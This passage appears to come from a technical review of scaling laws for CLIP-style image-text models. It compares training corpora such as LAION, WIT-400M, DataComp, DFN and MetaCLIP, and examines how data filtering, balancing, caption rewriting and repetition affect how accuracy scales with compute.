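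### Fitting a curve to the best models

Both studies plot error against training compute. The same amount of compute can train a small model for a long time or a large one briefly. In the LAION experiment, for example, ViT-B/32 with 34 billion samples seen, ViT-B/16 with 13 billion and ViT-L/14 with 3 billion all use about the same compute. Training each on three corpus sizes gave nine runs, with ImageNet accuracy ranging from 56.43% to 69.31%.

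The compute frontier keeps only the best result at each level of compute. Few runs use exactly the same amount, so Cherti and colleagues divided the compute axis into bins and took the best model from each. They then fitted a power law. Taking logarithms turns it into a straight line:

$$\log(\text{error})=\log a-c\log C$$

*C* is the compute and the exponent *c* is the steepness of the line.

The frontier relates error to training compute, not to the number of unique pairs. In the example above, the best run used ViT-L/14 and LAION-400M, although LAION-2B has almost six times as many pairs. A steeper line for one corpus therefore means that error falls faster as training compute on that corpus increases, not that each added pair reduces error more.

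### LAION and WIT-400M

Cherti and colleagues plotted the models OpenAI trained on WIT-400M alongside their own. The table gives the exponents they found and what those exponents imply. Retrieval error is 100% minus Recall@5 for image retrieval.

| Test | Exponent, LAION | Exponent, WIT-400M | Error removed by 10 times the compute, LAION | Same, WIT-400M | Compute needed to halve the error, LAION | Same, WIT-400M |
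|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.11 | 0.16 | 22% | 31% | 545 times | 76 times |
| Five variants of ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.24 | 26% | 42% | 207 times | 18 times |
| MS-COCO retrieval | 0.08 | 0.05 | 17% | 11% | 5,800 times | 1 million times |
| Flickr30K retrieval | 0.19 | 0.10 | 35% | 21% | 38 times | 1,024 times |

WIT-400M has the steeper line for classification, and LAION has it for retrieval. Neither corpus is simply better for scaling.

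The halving figures come from 2<sup>1/*c*</sup> and are approximate. An exponent printed as 0.05 could be anything from 0.045 to 0.055, which puts the last MS-COCO figure between 300,000 and 5 million. The figures also assume that the law holds well beyond the measured range. Cherti and colleagues' runs cover a 290-fold range of compute, over which the best ImageNet error fell from 42.6% to 22.0%, not quite half. OpenAI's three vision transformers cover only a 12-fold range.

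Rounding also makes it impossible to calculate where one line overtakes the other. Cherti and colleagues report the ImageNet lines as 5.86*C*<sup>−0.11</sup> and 23.18*C*<sup>−0.16</sup>. These lines cross near 9 × 10<sup>11</sup> units of compute, but if the true gap between the exponents is 0.04 rather than 0.05, they cross at about a thousand times that compute. The measured accuracies are a better guide. With ViT-B/32 and about 13 billion samples seen, the WIT-400M and LAION-400M models are almost equal on ImageNet (63.35% and 63.23%), and with ViT-L/14 the WIT-400M model leads by 2.5 points.

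### What three OpenAI models can show

OpenAI trained ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 on the same 400 million pairs, for 12.8 billion samples each. Their scaling line therefore reflects only the benefit of a larger model, not of longer training or a larger corpus.

This also skews the comparison. At low compute, the LAION frontier can include a big model trained briefly, which usually beats a small model trained for a long time. The WIT-400M line has only the small model there, so it starts from a higher error and looks steeper. A fairer comparison uses the same models, the same training length and 400 million pairs from each source. The table gives accuracy in percent. The exponents come from the change in error between ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, which needs about 12 times the compute. For the last two rows, Cherti and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the image vectors of labelled examples.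 CIFAR-100 is a set of very small photographs in 100 categories.

| Test | WIT-400M, B/32 | WIT-400M, L/14 | LAION-400M, B/32 | LAION-400M, L/14 | Exponent, WIT-400M | Exponent, LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 63.35 | 75.54 | 63.23 | 73.06 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Car models, zero-shot | 59.73 | 77.75 | 79.24 | 89.53 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| ImageNet, trained classifier | 75.61 | 84.39 | 74.90 | 81.77 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
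| CIFAR-100, trained classifier | 79.97 | 87.14 | 82.92 | 87.95 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

On ImageNet, LAION's exponent rises from 0.11 to 0.13, so part of the published gap comes from differences in how the two experiments were designed. The rest of the gap also appears with a trained classifier, which doesn't use the text encoder. OpenAI's larger model must therefore have learned something about ImageNet's photographs, beyond the category names, that LAION's model did not.

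A corpus can give higher accuracy without giving faster improvement, as the CIFAR-100 row shows. The LAION model is more accurate at both sizes, but its lead shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.8. Someone who tested only ViT-B/32 might wrongly expect the larger lead to persist.

In classifying car models, which corpus yields faster improvement depends on how you measure it. The WIT-400M model gained 18.0 points and the LAION model 10.3. But the LAION model started with much less error and cut it by 50%, compared with 45% for WIT-400M. A power law describes proportional changes in error, and by that measure LAION improved faster. This row is therefore a counterexample to the claim that WIT-400M scales better on classification in general.

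Small differences in how researchers run the test matter more for retrieval. Cherti and colleagues list a Recall@5 of 61.1% on MS-COCO for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, while Nezhurina and colleagues list 59.95% for the same model. Over a 12-fold range of compute, a difference that large at one end of the line changes the exponent by about 0.01, a fifth of the 0.05 reported for WIT-400M.

When Cherti and colleagues added OpenAI's ResNet models to the graphs, WIT-400M still had the steeper line on ImageNet and the flatter one on MS-COCO, which gives some further support for the overall pattern. Batch size doesn't explain the contrast, since changing it moved ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

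### Does the selection method explain it?

Cherti and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how each corpus was put together. OpenAI's procedure may have favoured pairs that resemble ImageNet, while LAION's similarity filter may have suited retrieval, which also ranks pairs by similarity. They suggest testing this hypothesis by filtering the same web pages with a stronger model and checking whether the slopes change.

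DataComp-1B comes close to that test, because it used a larger OpenAI model to score pairs from Common Crawl. Nezhurina and colleagues found that models scaled better on classification when trained on DataComp-1B than on LAION's data, but that the choice made little difference to retrieval. However, DataComp also kept only images that resembled ImageNet's, so we can't tell from this result how much of the improvement came from the stronger filter and how much from that rule. The result does show that selection can change how quickly models improve on one task and not another, even when the pairs come from the same archive.

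### Predictions for larger models

A scaling law is more convincing if it predicts results that its makers haven't seen. Cherti and colleagues used their scaling law for LAION to predict the performance of ViT-G/14, which is larger than any model they had trained. They expected it to reach 80.47% on ImageNet and a Recall@5 of 75.68% on MS-COCO after training on 34 billion samples.

LAION later trained such a model on LAION-2B, and Wortsman (2023) reported in *REACHING 80% ZERO-SHOT ACCURACY WITH OPENCLIP* that it reached 80.1% on ImageNet and 74.9% on MS-COCO. Both results are close to the predictions, but the predictions were only slightly higher than the 77.97% and 73.43% already reached by ViT-H/14, the best model in the original experiment. The new model achieved about 85% of the predicted gain on ImageNet and 65% on MS-COCO.

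The ImageNet shortfall of about 0.4 points is no larger than the difference between two identical runs, but both predictions were too high, as expected from a straight line with no error floor. This is only a rough check because the prediction assumed the original training recipe and a run of exactly 34 billion samples.

### A curve with a floor

Nezhurina and colleagues used a more flexible formula:

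$$\text{error}=A(C+B)^{-\alpha}+E$$

*E* is the irreducible error, and *B* keeps the error from rising above 100% when compute is close to zero. For CLIP models trained on DataComp and tested on ImageNet, the fitted values are *A* = 57.862, *α* = 0.227 and *E* = 0.111, with compute in GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations) and error as a fraction.

Training ViT-L/14 on 12.8 billion samples takes 2.14 × 10<sup>12</sup> GFLOPs. At that scale *B* is too small to matter, so the predicted error is

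$$57.862\times(2.14\times10^{12})^{-0.227}+0.111\approx0.092+0.111=0.203$$

That is an accuracy of 79.7%, which matches the researchers' prediction of 79.6% apart from rounding. The same calculation with their MS-COCO constants gives a Recall@5 of 70.5%, while Gadre and colleagues' DataComp model scored 69.9%.

The printed value of *B*, 18.391, can't be right as it stands. With no training, the formula would give an error of 57.862 × 18.391<sup>−0.227</sup> + 0.111, or about 30 (3,000%). If 18.391 is instead the natural logarithm of *B*, then *B* is *e*<sup>18.391</sup>, or about 97 million GFLOPs, and the error with no training is 1.00. This is close to the 99.9% error of a model that guesses at random among 1,000 categories. The MS-COCO constants also give a sensible error (0.997) only if the printed value is a logarithm.

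On this curve, cutting the error from 40% to 20% takes about 180 times the compute, and halving it again is impossible because 10% is below the floor of 11.1%. On the LAION line without a floor, both halvings are possible, and each takes 545 times the compute.

### Why the exponents don't compare

DataComp's exponent of 0.227 is about twice LAION's 0.11, but this doesn't mean that models improve twice as fast on DataComp, because only the DataComp fit includes a floor. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a curve with a floor has no single slope. Away from very small scales, its slope at any point is

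$$\text{local exponent}=\alpha\left(1-\frac{E}{\text{error}}\right)$$

On the DataComp curve, the local exponent is 0.16 where the error is 40% and 0.10 where it is 20%. Fitting straight lines to different parts of that one curve could therefore give exponents as far apart as those of WIT-400M and LAION.

Cherti and colleagues needed about 290 times the compute to reduce error from 42.6% to 22.0% on LAION. The DataComp curve from Nezhurina and colleagues covers the same range with about 107 times the compute, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.14 rather than LAION's 0.12. The difference is real but much smaller when measured over the same range of error, and the corpus may not explain all of it. Nezhurina and colleagues tuned every run and mostly avoided repeated pairs, while repetition in the LAION experiment was heaviest in the longest runs and probably flattened the curve there.

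Floors are also hard to estimate. Nezhurina and colleagues fitted DataComp twice, once using runs where the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, fell gradually towards the end of training, and once using runs where it stayed the same throughout. For MS-COCO retrieval, the two fits gave very different constants.

| | Falling learning rate | Constant learning rate |
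|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 0.230 | 0.123 |
| Floor (%) | 21.6 | 8.9 |
| Error at 10<sup>11</sup> GFLOPs (%) | 37.5 | 38.6 |
| Error at 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> GFLOPs (%) | 32.6 | 33.2 |
| Error at 10<sup>15</sup> GFLOPs (%) | 23.5 | 18.5 |

The last three rows are calculated from the fitted constants. The two curves are about a point apart at the first two levels of compute, which are near the top of the measured range. But one exponent is nearly twice the other, and far beyond the measured range the curves cross and end up five points apart. Both columns use the same corpus, so a difference this large between two corpora's exponents would prove little by itself. The researchers warn that exponents alone don't show which model scales better, and they instead compare the slopes of the fitted curves at chosen levels of compute.

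The same problem has arisen in studies of other kinds of model. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) fitted scaling laws to models trained on both text and images, then refitted them with lower floors, and every exponent fell. The two designs it compared on multimodal data kept the same ranking at every floor, but the predicted crossing points were more sensitive to the choice of floor. This suggests checking a comparison of corpora by giving both the same floor, varying it and seeing whether the ranking holds.

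*Gemstones* (McLeish, 2025) found that recommendations drawn from scaling laws for language models can depend heavily on experimental design and on which checkpoints are included in the fit. Readers often can't check these choices. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law studies, found analysis code for only 19 of 42 papers. Nezhurina and colleagues released their code and raw results.

### Is the floor worth including?

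To choose between formulas, Nezhurina and colleagues fitted each one to CLIP training runs on DataComp below 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> GFLOPs and checked which better predicted the results of the largest runs. The table shows ImageNet accuracy, in percent, for the two largest runs.

| Model, 3.07 billion samples seen | Measured | Predicted with a floor | Predicted without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 76.6 | 75.9 | 77.7 |
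| ViT-H/14 | 78.4 | 77.9 | 80.5 |

The prediction errors are good evidence that the curve bends. The formula with a floor had a typical error of 0.6 points, compared with 1.7 for the formula without one. Without a floor, the prediction for ViT-H/14 was 2.1 points too high, even though that run used less than three times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

The evidence is weaker about where the curve levels off. The formula with a floor slightly underestimated both models' accuracy, so its estimate of the floor may have been too high. In an earlier fit with fewer runs, two of the three held-out CLIP models had measured accuracies outside their 95% confidence intervals. Those intervals account for uncertainty in the formula's constants but not for the possibility that the formula is wrong, so they are probably too narrow for predictions far beyond the data.

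### Re-LAION, DataComp and DFN

Nezhurina and colleagues used this method to compare corpora across many models rather than a handful, training 15 model configurations for up to 11 different lengths. Even the longest runs, with 3.07 billion samples seen, went through a corpus of 1.4 billion pairs only about twice. From the smallest to the largest run on the DataComp frontier, the number of samples grew 2,400-fold and the compute per sample 31-fold, so total compute grew about 73,000-fold.

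On ImageNet, error fell faster with DataComp than with Re-LAION, but the two curves for MS-COCO image retrieval were nearly the same. The researchers found the same ranking of the corpora with MaMMUT, a related model that also learns to write captions.

The tables of fitted constants cover only DataComp, so it is unclear how much steeper its curve is than Re-LAION's. DataComp's curve is also based on more evidence. The main set of experiments used about 1.06 million GPU-hours for DataComp and 170,000 for Re-LAION.

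DFN led on both tasks, but its runs were shorter, so the comparison ends near 10<sup>11</sup> GFLOPs, a twentieth of the compute needed to train ViT-L/14 on 12.8 billion samples. The DFN models had lower error at every scale in that range, which is clear evidence that they perform better for the same compute. The researchers also describe DFN as scaling more strongly, but they acknowledge that this trend is less certain because they had fewer measurements. In full-length ViT-L/14 runs by other groups, the DFN model beat the DataComp model on both tasks, which suggests that the lead lasts but doesn't show that it grows.

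In the revised paper, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Nezhurina and colleagues made DFN's advantage one of their two main findings. The DFN filter was trained on ImageNet and MS-COCO data, so it would be useful to see the same curves for tests that were not used to build the corpus.

Nezhurina and colleagues also added OpenAI's three models to their graphs. As in 2022, WIT-400M did better than LAION's data on classification and worse on retrieval. This agreement supports the earlier LAION results, because the new runs were far more numerous and repeated little data. It adds no evidence about WIT-400M, since the OpenAI models are the same three as before.

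They conclude that DataComp, a public corpus, matches the scaling of OpenAI's private WIT-400M on classification and beats it on retrieval. At the ViT-L/14 scale, DataComp also yields higher classification accuracy, with its model leading OpenAI's by almost four points on ImageNet.

### More compute eventually needs more pairs

These curves track compute, but extending them very far requires new data. Nezhurina and colleagues also estimated how many samples to train a CLIP model on for the best result at a given compute budget. For 2.14 × 10<sup>12</sup> GFLOPs, they estimated 23 billion samples (95% confidence interval 19 to 28 billion) and a model smaller than ViT-L/14. The predicted accuracy was 79.4%, almost the same as for ViT-L/14 with 12.8 billion samples, so developers can trade model size against training length to some extent.

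Their estimates for two nearby budgets imply that ten times the compute calls for about five times as many samples and a model that uses about twice as much compute per pair. The curve assumes that most of those samples are new. But 23 billion samples would already require about 16 passes through a corpus of 1.4 billion pairs, and even CommonPool has fewer pairs than that before filtering.

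## Can better selection of data replace a larger corpus?

Gadre and colleagues designed DataComp, a competition in which only the data can change, to measure how much selection helps. Entrants choose image-text pairs from a shared pool, train a fixed model with fixed code, and score it on 38 tests. The pools range from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion pairs. The number of samples seen in training always equals the size of the pool, so an entrant who keeps a tenth of the pairs trains on each one ten times.

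At the largest size, a ViT-L/14 model trained on the unfiltered pool reached about 72.3% accuracy on ImageNet. The same model trained on DataComp-1B, the 1.4 billion pairs that Gadre and colleagues selected from the pool, reached 79.2%. Discarding almost nine-tenths of the pairs raised accuracy by 6.9 points with no extra training. The ranking of filters was mostly the same at all four sizes, so researchers can compare filters in runs that take 4 GPU-hours instead of 40,000.

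### What makes a good filter?

Fang and colleagues found no relationship between a CLIP model's accuracy and how well it selects training pairs. Some models selected training data as well as OpenAI's models did, although their ImageNet accuracy was about 30% lower.

The quality of the filter's own training data mattered much more. Fang and colleagues trained filters on 10 million pairs from CC12M, then gradually replaced those pairs with unfiltered web data. The filters' ImageNet accuracy declined steadily, but their usefulness as filters dropped as soon as a small share of the pairs was unfiltered, and the data they selected were then only slightly better than the unfiltered pool. Presumably a model that trains on mismatched pairs learns to accept them.

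The filter also needs to compare the image with the text. When a classifier filtered a pool of 128 million pairs only by how closely the images resembled ImageNet's, training on the selected data gave 26.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 17.6% without filtering. Filtering with a CLIP model trained on CC12M gave 28.9%, although this filter used no ImageNet images as a reference. The CLIP filter's lead over the classifier was larger on the average of all 38 tests (33.5% compared with 29.5%).

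The final data filtering network was trained in its last step on ImageNet, MS-COCO and Flickr30K. Fang and colleagues measured the effect of that step by selecting data with versions of the network trained with and without it, then training a ViT-B/16 on each selection for 1.28 billion samples.

| Test | Without the extra training (%) | With it (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.4 | 67.8 | 5.4 |
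| Variants of ImageNet | 50.8 | 54.0 | 3.2 |
| Retrieval | 51.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 |
| Average of 38 tests | 55.0 | 56.0 | 1.0 |

The gain on ImageNet is more than five times the average gain, so ImageNet overstates how much better the selected data are in general. The ImageNet gain doesn't come from leaked test answers. This step alone could account for the 2.2-point lead of DFN's ViT-L/14 over DataComp's on ImageNet.

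### How much compute is a better corpus worth?

In the scores that Nezhurina and colleagues list, a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B reached 75.2% on ImageNet after 34 billion samples. The same architecture reached 79.2% after 12.8 billion samples from DataComp-1B and 81.4% after 13 billion from DFN-2B, though the filter used to select DFN-2B's data was trained on ImageNet.

The exponent of 0.11 that Cherti and colleagues fitted to the LAION models can convert the ImageNet gap into compute. Going from 75.2% to 79.2% reduces the error from 24.8% to 20.8%, so a developer who kept using LAION would have to multiply compute by

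$$\left(\frac{24.8}{20.8}\right)^{1/0.11}\approx 5$$

The LAION model had already trained on 2.7 times as many samples as the DataComp model, so matching DataComp would take about 13 times the DataComp model's compute. The same calculation for DFN gives about 35 times.

Larger LAION models provide a check on the first figure. A ViT-g/14 trained with nine times the DataComp model's compute reached 78.5% on ImageNet, slightly below the DataComp model's 79.2%. A ViT-G/14 trained with about 18 times the compute reached 80.1%. Matching the DataComp model with LAION data therefore probably takes between 9 and 18 times the compute.

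On MS-COCO image retrieval, however, the DataComp model's Recall@5 was slightly lower than the LAION model's (69.9% compared with 70.5%), so its only advantage there was that it needed less training.

### Limiting common terms

MetaCLIP's method doesn't judge whether a caption fits its image. It changes how often different subjects appear. Chuang and colleagues set out the procedure in detail:

1. Compile a list of about 500,000 terms from Wikipedia and WordNet.
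2. Find every term on the list that occurs in each caption.
3. Count how many captions in the whole pool match each term.
4. Set a limit *t*, such as 20,000. A term with fewer matches gets a probability of 1, and any other term gets *t* divided by its number of matches.
5. For each pair, make a random draw for each matching term with that term's probability. Keep the pair if any draw succeeds.

The word "photo" matched 54 million captions in MetaCLIP's first pool, so with a limit of 20,000, each of those captions has a 1 in 2,700 chance of being kept for that word. If "dog" matched 4 million captions and "mangosteen" matched 5,000, then, ignoring other words, "photo of a dog" would have about a 1 in 190 chance of staying in the corpus, while "photo of a mangosteen" would be certain to stay. The corpus can therefore contain far more than 20,000 captions with the word "photo", since many of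 them also name something rare.

The right limit depends on the size of the pool. In a larger pool, more terms exceed a fixed limit, and the method discards more of their examples. For their corpus of 2.5 billion pairs, the MetaCLIP researchers raised the limit to 170,000, which kept the share of matches from terms below the limit at 6%.

Balancing works well compared with LAION's similarity filter. In tests by Udandarao and colleagues, a ViT-L/14 trained on 400 million MetaCLIP pairs beat one trained on LAION-400M by 3.5 points on ImageNet, though both corpora came from Common Crawl and are about the same size. Size still mattered with balanced data, since going from 400 million to 2.5 billion MetaCLIP pairs added another 3 points with the same number of samples seen.

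*DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) points out that a limit based on captions ignores what the images show, so MetaCLIP may keep thousands of near-identical product photos if their captions differ. The paper therefore combined MetaCLIP's method with a second step that groups similar images and balances the groups.

### Balancing every language

MetaCLIP 2 extends the method to more than 300 languages. A limit of 170,000 suits English but is too high for a language with few pairs, because even its common words may fall below it. Chuang and colleagues therefore chose a separate limit for each language to keep the 6% share. For a ViT-B/32 model trained on all languages, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.1% to 64.7%, but a model trained only on English reached 67.5%.

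Larger models and longer training closed that gap. English samples make up 44% of the worldwide corpus, so training on it takes 2.3 times as many samples as English-only training to include the same number of English ones.

| Model | Languages | Samples seen | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | English | 13 billion | 79.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | All | 29 billion | 78.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | English | 13 billion | 80.4 |
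| ViT-H/14 | All | 13 billion | 79.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | All | 29 billion | 81.3 |

Chuang and colleagues conclude that with a large enough model, pairs in other languages improve performance in English. Their evidence suggests this but doesn't establish it, because they lengthened the worldwide run by making each batch 2.3 times as large, and larger batches can help by themselves. An English-only run with the same batch size would show how much of the 0.9-point gain came from the other languages. The benefit of English pairs to performance in other languages is clearer, since adding them raised the ViT-H/14's Recall@1 for multilingual text retrieval from 59.9% to 64.3%.

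### Choosing each batch by its concepts

Filtering discards image-text pairs before training starts, so they cannot be selected later. In *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) instead kept the whole pool and chose pairs during training.

Researchers in one study labelled the objects in 128 million image-text pairs from DataComp's pool. The image tagger RAM++ suggested concepts, and a second model, GroundingDINO, had to locate each one in the image. This left 12,253 concepts. At each training step, their program draws 20,480 pairs at random and trains on only 4,096 of them.

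For classification, the program tries to give every concept a similar number of appearances in the batch. It adds one pair at a time, always taking the pair with the highest score:

$$h=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\left(\frac{t_c-n_c}{t_c}+\frac{1}{F_c}\right)$$

*C* is the set of concepts in the image, *t<sub>c</sub>* is the target number of appearances for concept *c*, *n<sub>c</sub>* is the number already in the batch, and *F<sub>c</sub>* is the number among the 20,480 candidates. A concept that has reached its target adds nothing to the score.

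Suppose the target is 40 pictures of every concept in a batch. The batch already has 30 pictures of dogs, and the candidates include 600 more. Each dog picture scores 10/40 + 1/600, or about 0.25. If the batch has no pictures of wrens and the candidates include only two, each wren picture scores 1 + 1/2, or 1.5, so a wren picture goes in first. In one example from the study, a batch chosen this way contained 3,234 concepts, compared with 1,945 in a random batch.

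The table shows accuracy for ViT-B/32 models after 128 million samples, with batches chosen at random or by concept.

| Training data | ImageNet, random (%) | ImageNet, by concept (%) | "Let It Wag!", random (%) | "Let It Wag!", by concept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pairs | 17.3 | 21.9 | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| Unfiltered images, rewritten captions | 21.7 | 26.7 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Top 30% by CLIP similarity | 27.3 | 30.1 | 10.7 | 12.7 |

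Choosing batches by concept improved accuracy in every row, both on rare concepts and on ImageNet, but an ordinary similarity filter helped more. The filter raised ImageNet accuracy by 10 points, compared with 4.6 for concept-based batches, and more than doubled accuracy on rare concepts. Concept-based batches still helped on filtered data, but by less.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared their method with a version of MetaCLIP's balancing, which scored 18.2% on ImageNet and averaged worse than random sampling across their classification tests. This is weak evidence against MetaCLIP itself, because they applied the limit to their own image labels, with a far shorter list of concepts and a much smaller pool than MetaCLIP's.

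Retrieval tests need different batches from classification tests, because MS-COCO photographs usually show several objects, while ImageNet photographs often show one. For retrieval, the program picks the images with the most labelled concepts, and average Recall@1 on MS-COCO and Flickr30K rose from 12.9% to 16.4%. A single selection rule may not be best for both kinds of test, which is consistent with DataComp-1B improving classification but not retrieval.

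In a run ten times as long, random sampling needed 3.2 times as much compute to match concept-based batches on ImageNet, and twice as much for retrieval. The advantage of concept-based batches shrank slightly later in training, when some pairs might have been reused up to 50 times. These figures exclude the work of labelling 128 million images, though developers can reuse the labels in many training runs. The study doesn't show whether the method works for the largest models.

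### Rewriting the captions

Replacing the captions is another way to get more from the same images. Ghosh and colleagues prompted Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that can describe images, to write a new caption for each image using the image itself, its web caption and a list of detected objects.

With random batches, the new captions raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.4 points. Retrieval improved far more, with average Recall@1 rising from 12.9% to 32.6%, probably because the generated captions are much more like MS-COCO's than web text is. On rare concepts the gain was only 0.8 points, and with concept-based batches the rewritten captions were slightly worse than the originals. The captioning model can add detail about a scene, but it may fail to name uncommon things, such as an obscure bird species.

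As with BLIP's captions for YFCC, some of the gain comes from what the caption-writing model had already learned elsewhere.

Rewriting captions still seems to help in larger corpora. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) cites earlier work in which 30 million images with long generated captions were enough to train a model from scratch, and other work in which long captions still helped with billions of pairs.

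Some of the newest methods combine rewriting with filtering. *TuringViT* (2026) removes low-quality images from DataComp-1B and LAION-2B, generates captions for the rest, and then filters the resulting pairs. The filter scores each pair relative to a sample of other pairs, so a generic caption that would suit many images has less of an advantage.

*What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) keeps the original captions but tests them phrase by phrase. It first keeps the 70% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. It then swaps phrases in each remaining caption and measures how the match with the image changes. If "a dog on a beach" and "a dog on a lawn" fit a photograph about equally well, the pair ranks low because the caption's details do little to identify the image. The final selection is half the original corpus.

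### When the good pairs run out

A strict filter leaves fewer pairs, so a long training run has to repeat them more often. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, measured when this repetition becomes a problem. They applied a similarity filter like LAION's to 128 million pairs from DataComp and kept about 10% of them. They trained ViT-B/32 models on the filtered and unfiltered data for up to 640 million samples.

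At 128 million samples seen, the model trained on filtered data scored an average of 7.5 points higher across 18 tests than the model trained on the full, unfiltered pool. The gap shrank as training continued, and after about 450 million samples the unfiltered data gave better results. By then, the first model had seen each of its pairs about 35 times, while the second had seen each of its pairs only three or four times.

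To predict such crossovers, Goyal and colleagues began with a power law with a floor, error = *an<sup>b</sup>* + *d*, where *n* is the number of samples seen and *b* is negative. They then let *b* shrink each time the model repeats the data:

$$b_{k+1}=b\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

Here *b<sub>k+1</sub>* applies to a pair that the model has already seen *k* times, and *τ* is the number of repeats after which *b* has halved. If the corpus has *N* pairs and every pass covers all of them, the error after *k* passes is

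$$\text{error}_k=d+aN^{b}\prod_{j=2}^{k}\left(\frac{j}{j-1}\right)^{b_j}$$

Each factor in the product is the share of the error above the floor that remains after one more pass.

Goyal and colleagues divided the pool by quality and estimated a *b* of −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth-best. If *τ* were 4 for the best tenth, for example, its *b* would shrink to −0.09 by the fifth pass, and fresh pairs from the fourth-best tenth would be more useful. That fifth pass would remove 2.0% of the error above the floor, whereas the same number of new pairs from the best tenth would remove 3.9%. The tenth pass would remove 0.4%, compared with 1.9% for new pairs.

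How strictly to filter therefore depends on the length of training. On their ImageNet curves, the top 10% of the pool worked best up to 100 million samples, the top 20% up to about 350 million, and the top 30% after that. With one scoring method, the top 30% was still the best of the four cuts they tried at 640 million samples. So the crossover at 450 million samples is evidence against keeping only a tenth of the pool for a long run, not against filtering in general.

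### Would the crossover come at the same point in a larger pool?

Better selection probably cannot replace a larger corpus. A pool ten times as large has ten times as many filtered pairs, so 35 passes over them would take 4.5 billion samples instead of 450 million. Repeats may also lose their value more slowly in a larger pool. CLIP training compares each image with the captions of other images, and ten times as many pairs allow a hundred times as many comparisons. In Goyal and colleagues' formula, *τ* therefore grows in proportion to the size of the pool.

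This reasoning is loose, because training makes only a small fraction of the possible comparisons. With batches of 4,096 and 35 passes, each image is compared with at most about 143,000 of the 12.8 million filtered captions, or around 1%. Still, the DataComp experiments on repetition support its conclusion, since ten passes reduce accuracy far less with 128 million pairs than with 12.8 million.

Goyal and colleagues say they don't know whether their estimates hold for a pool 100 times as large. Thirty-five passes over DataComp-1B would take about 49 billion samples, almost four times as many as the run that reached 79.2% used.

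It is uncertain how much training for nine passes over the same data reduces accuracy. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the shortfall of their large MaMMUT model to repetition. The model reached 80.3% on ImageNet, below the predicted 82.0% and outside the prediction's 95% confidence interval of 81.5% to 82.6%.

Two other results from the same study weaken that explanation. An ordinary CLIP model with the same amount of repetition fell only 0.4 points short of its prediction. A second curve for MaMMUT, based on samples seen instead of compute, predicted 79.9% for a run with the same compute and slightly more samples. By that estimate, the model did not fall short. Repetition probably lowered performance somewhat, but the 1.7-point gap could also be due to an error in the first curve.

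Selection can make a corpus smaller, but a strict filter needs a much larger pool of raw pairs to leave enough data for training without repetition. Gadre and colleagues found 88 billion image links in Common Crawl. At the success rate they had with the links they tried, the full set would have given about 29 billion usable pairs, and a filter as strict as DataComp-1B's would keep roughly 3 billion of them. To build DFN-5B, Fang and colleagues had to add 30 billion web images from outside DataComp. Their ViT-H/14 reached 84.4% on ImageNet after training on 39 billion samples from DFN-5B, or about eight passes through the dataset.

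### Does selection lift the curve or steepen it?

If better data selection raises the scaling curve without making it steeper, the benefit is like multiplying compute by a fixed factor, but if selection also makes the curve steeper, the benefit grows with scale.

With a fixed pool, strict filtering improves performance early in training but slows later gains, as Goyal and colleagues found. If the pool grows along with training, the number of repeats stays the same and the advantage can last. In the runs by Ghosh and colleagues, keeping the top 30% of 128 million pairs cut ImageNet error from 82.7% to 72.7%, a relative reduction of 12%. At the 12.8-billion scale, DataComp-1B cut it from 27.7% to 20.8%, a relative reduction of 25%. The same relative reduction at both scales would mean that selection lowered error without changing how fast it fell with scale, so the larger reduction at the larger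 scale suggests that selection also made it fall faster. The comparison is rough, though, because the models differ and DataComp-1B also favoured images like ImageNet's.

The fitted curves from Nezhurina and colleagues are better evidence. DataComp's curve was steeper than Re-LAION's on ImageNet but not on MS-COCO retrieval. It is uncertain whether DFN's lead grows with scale.

Goyal and colleagues found that the exponent *b* was steeper for better pairs, but their formula would have given this result even if better data had only lifted performance without changing the slope. They used the same *a* for every part of the pool, so differences in quality could appear only in *b* and *τ*.

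Better selection probably improves zero-shot performance at a given scale on many tests, as long as the selected pairs don't run out. The clearest evidence that it also makes performance improve faster with scale comes from ImageNet, the test that DataComp's selection rules were designed to favour.
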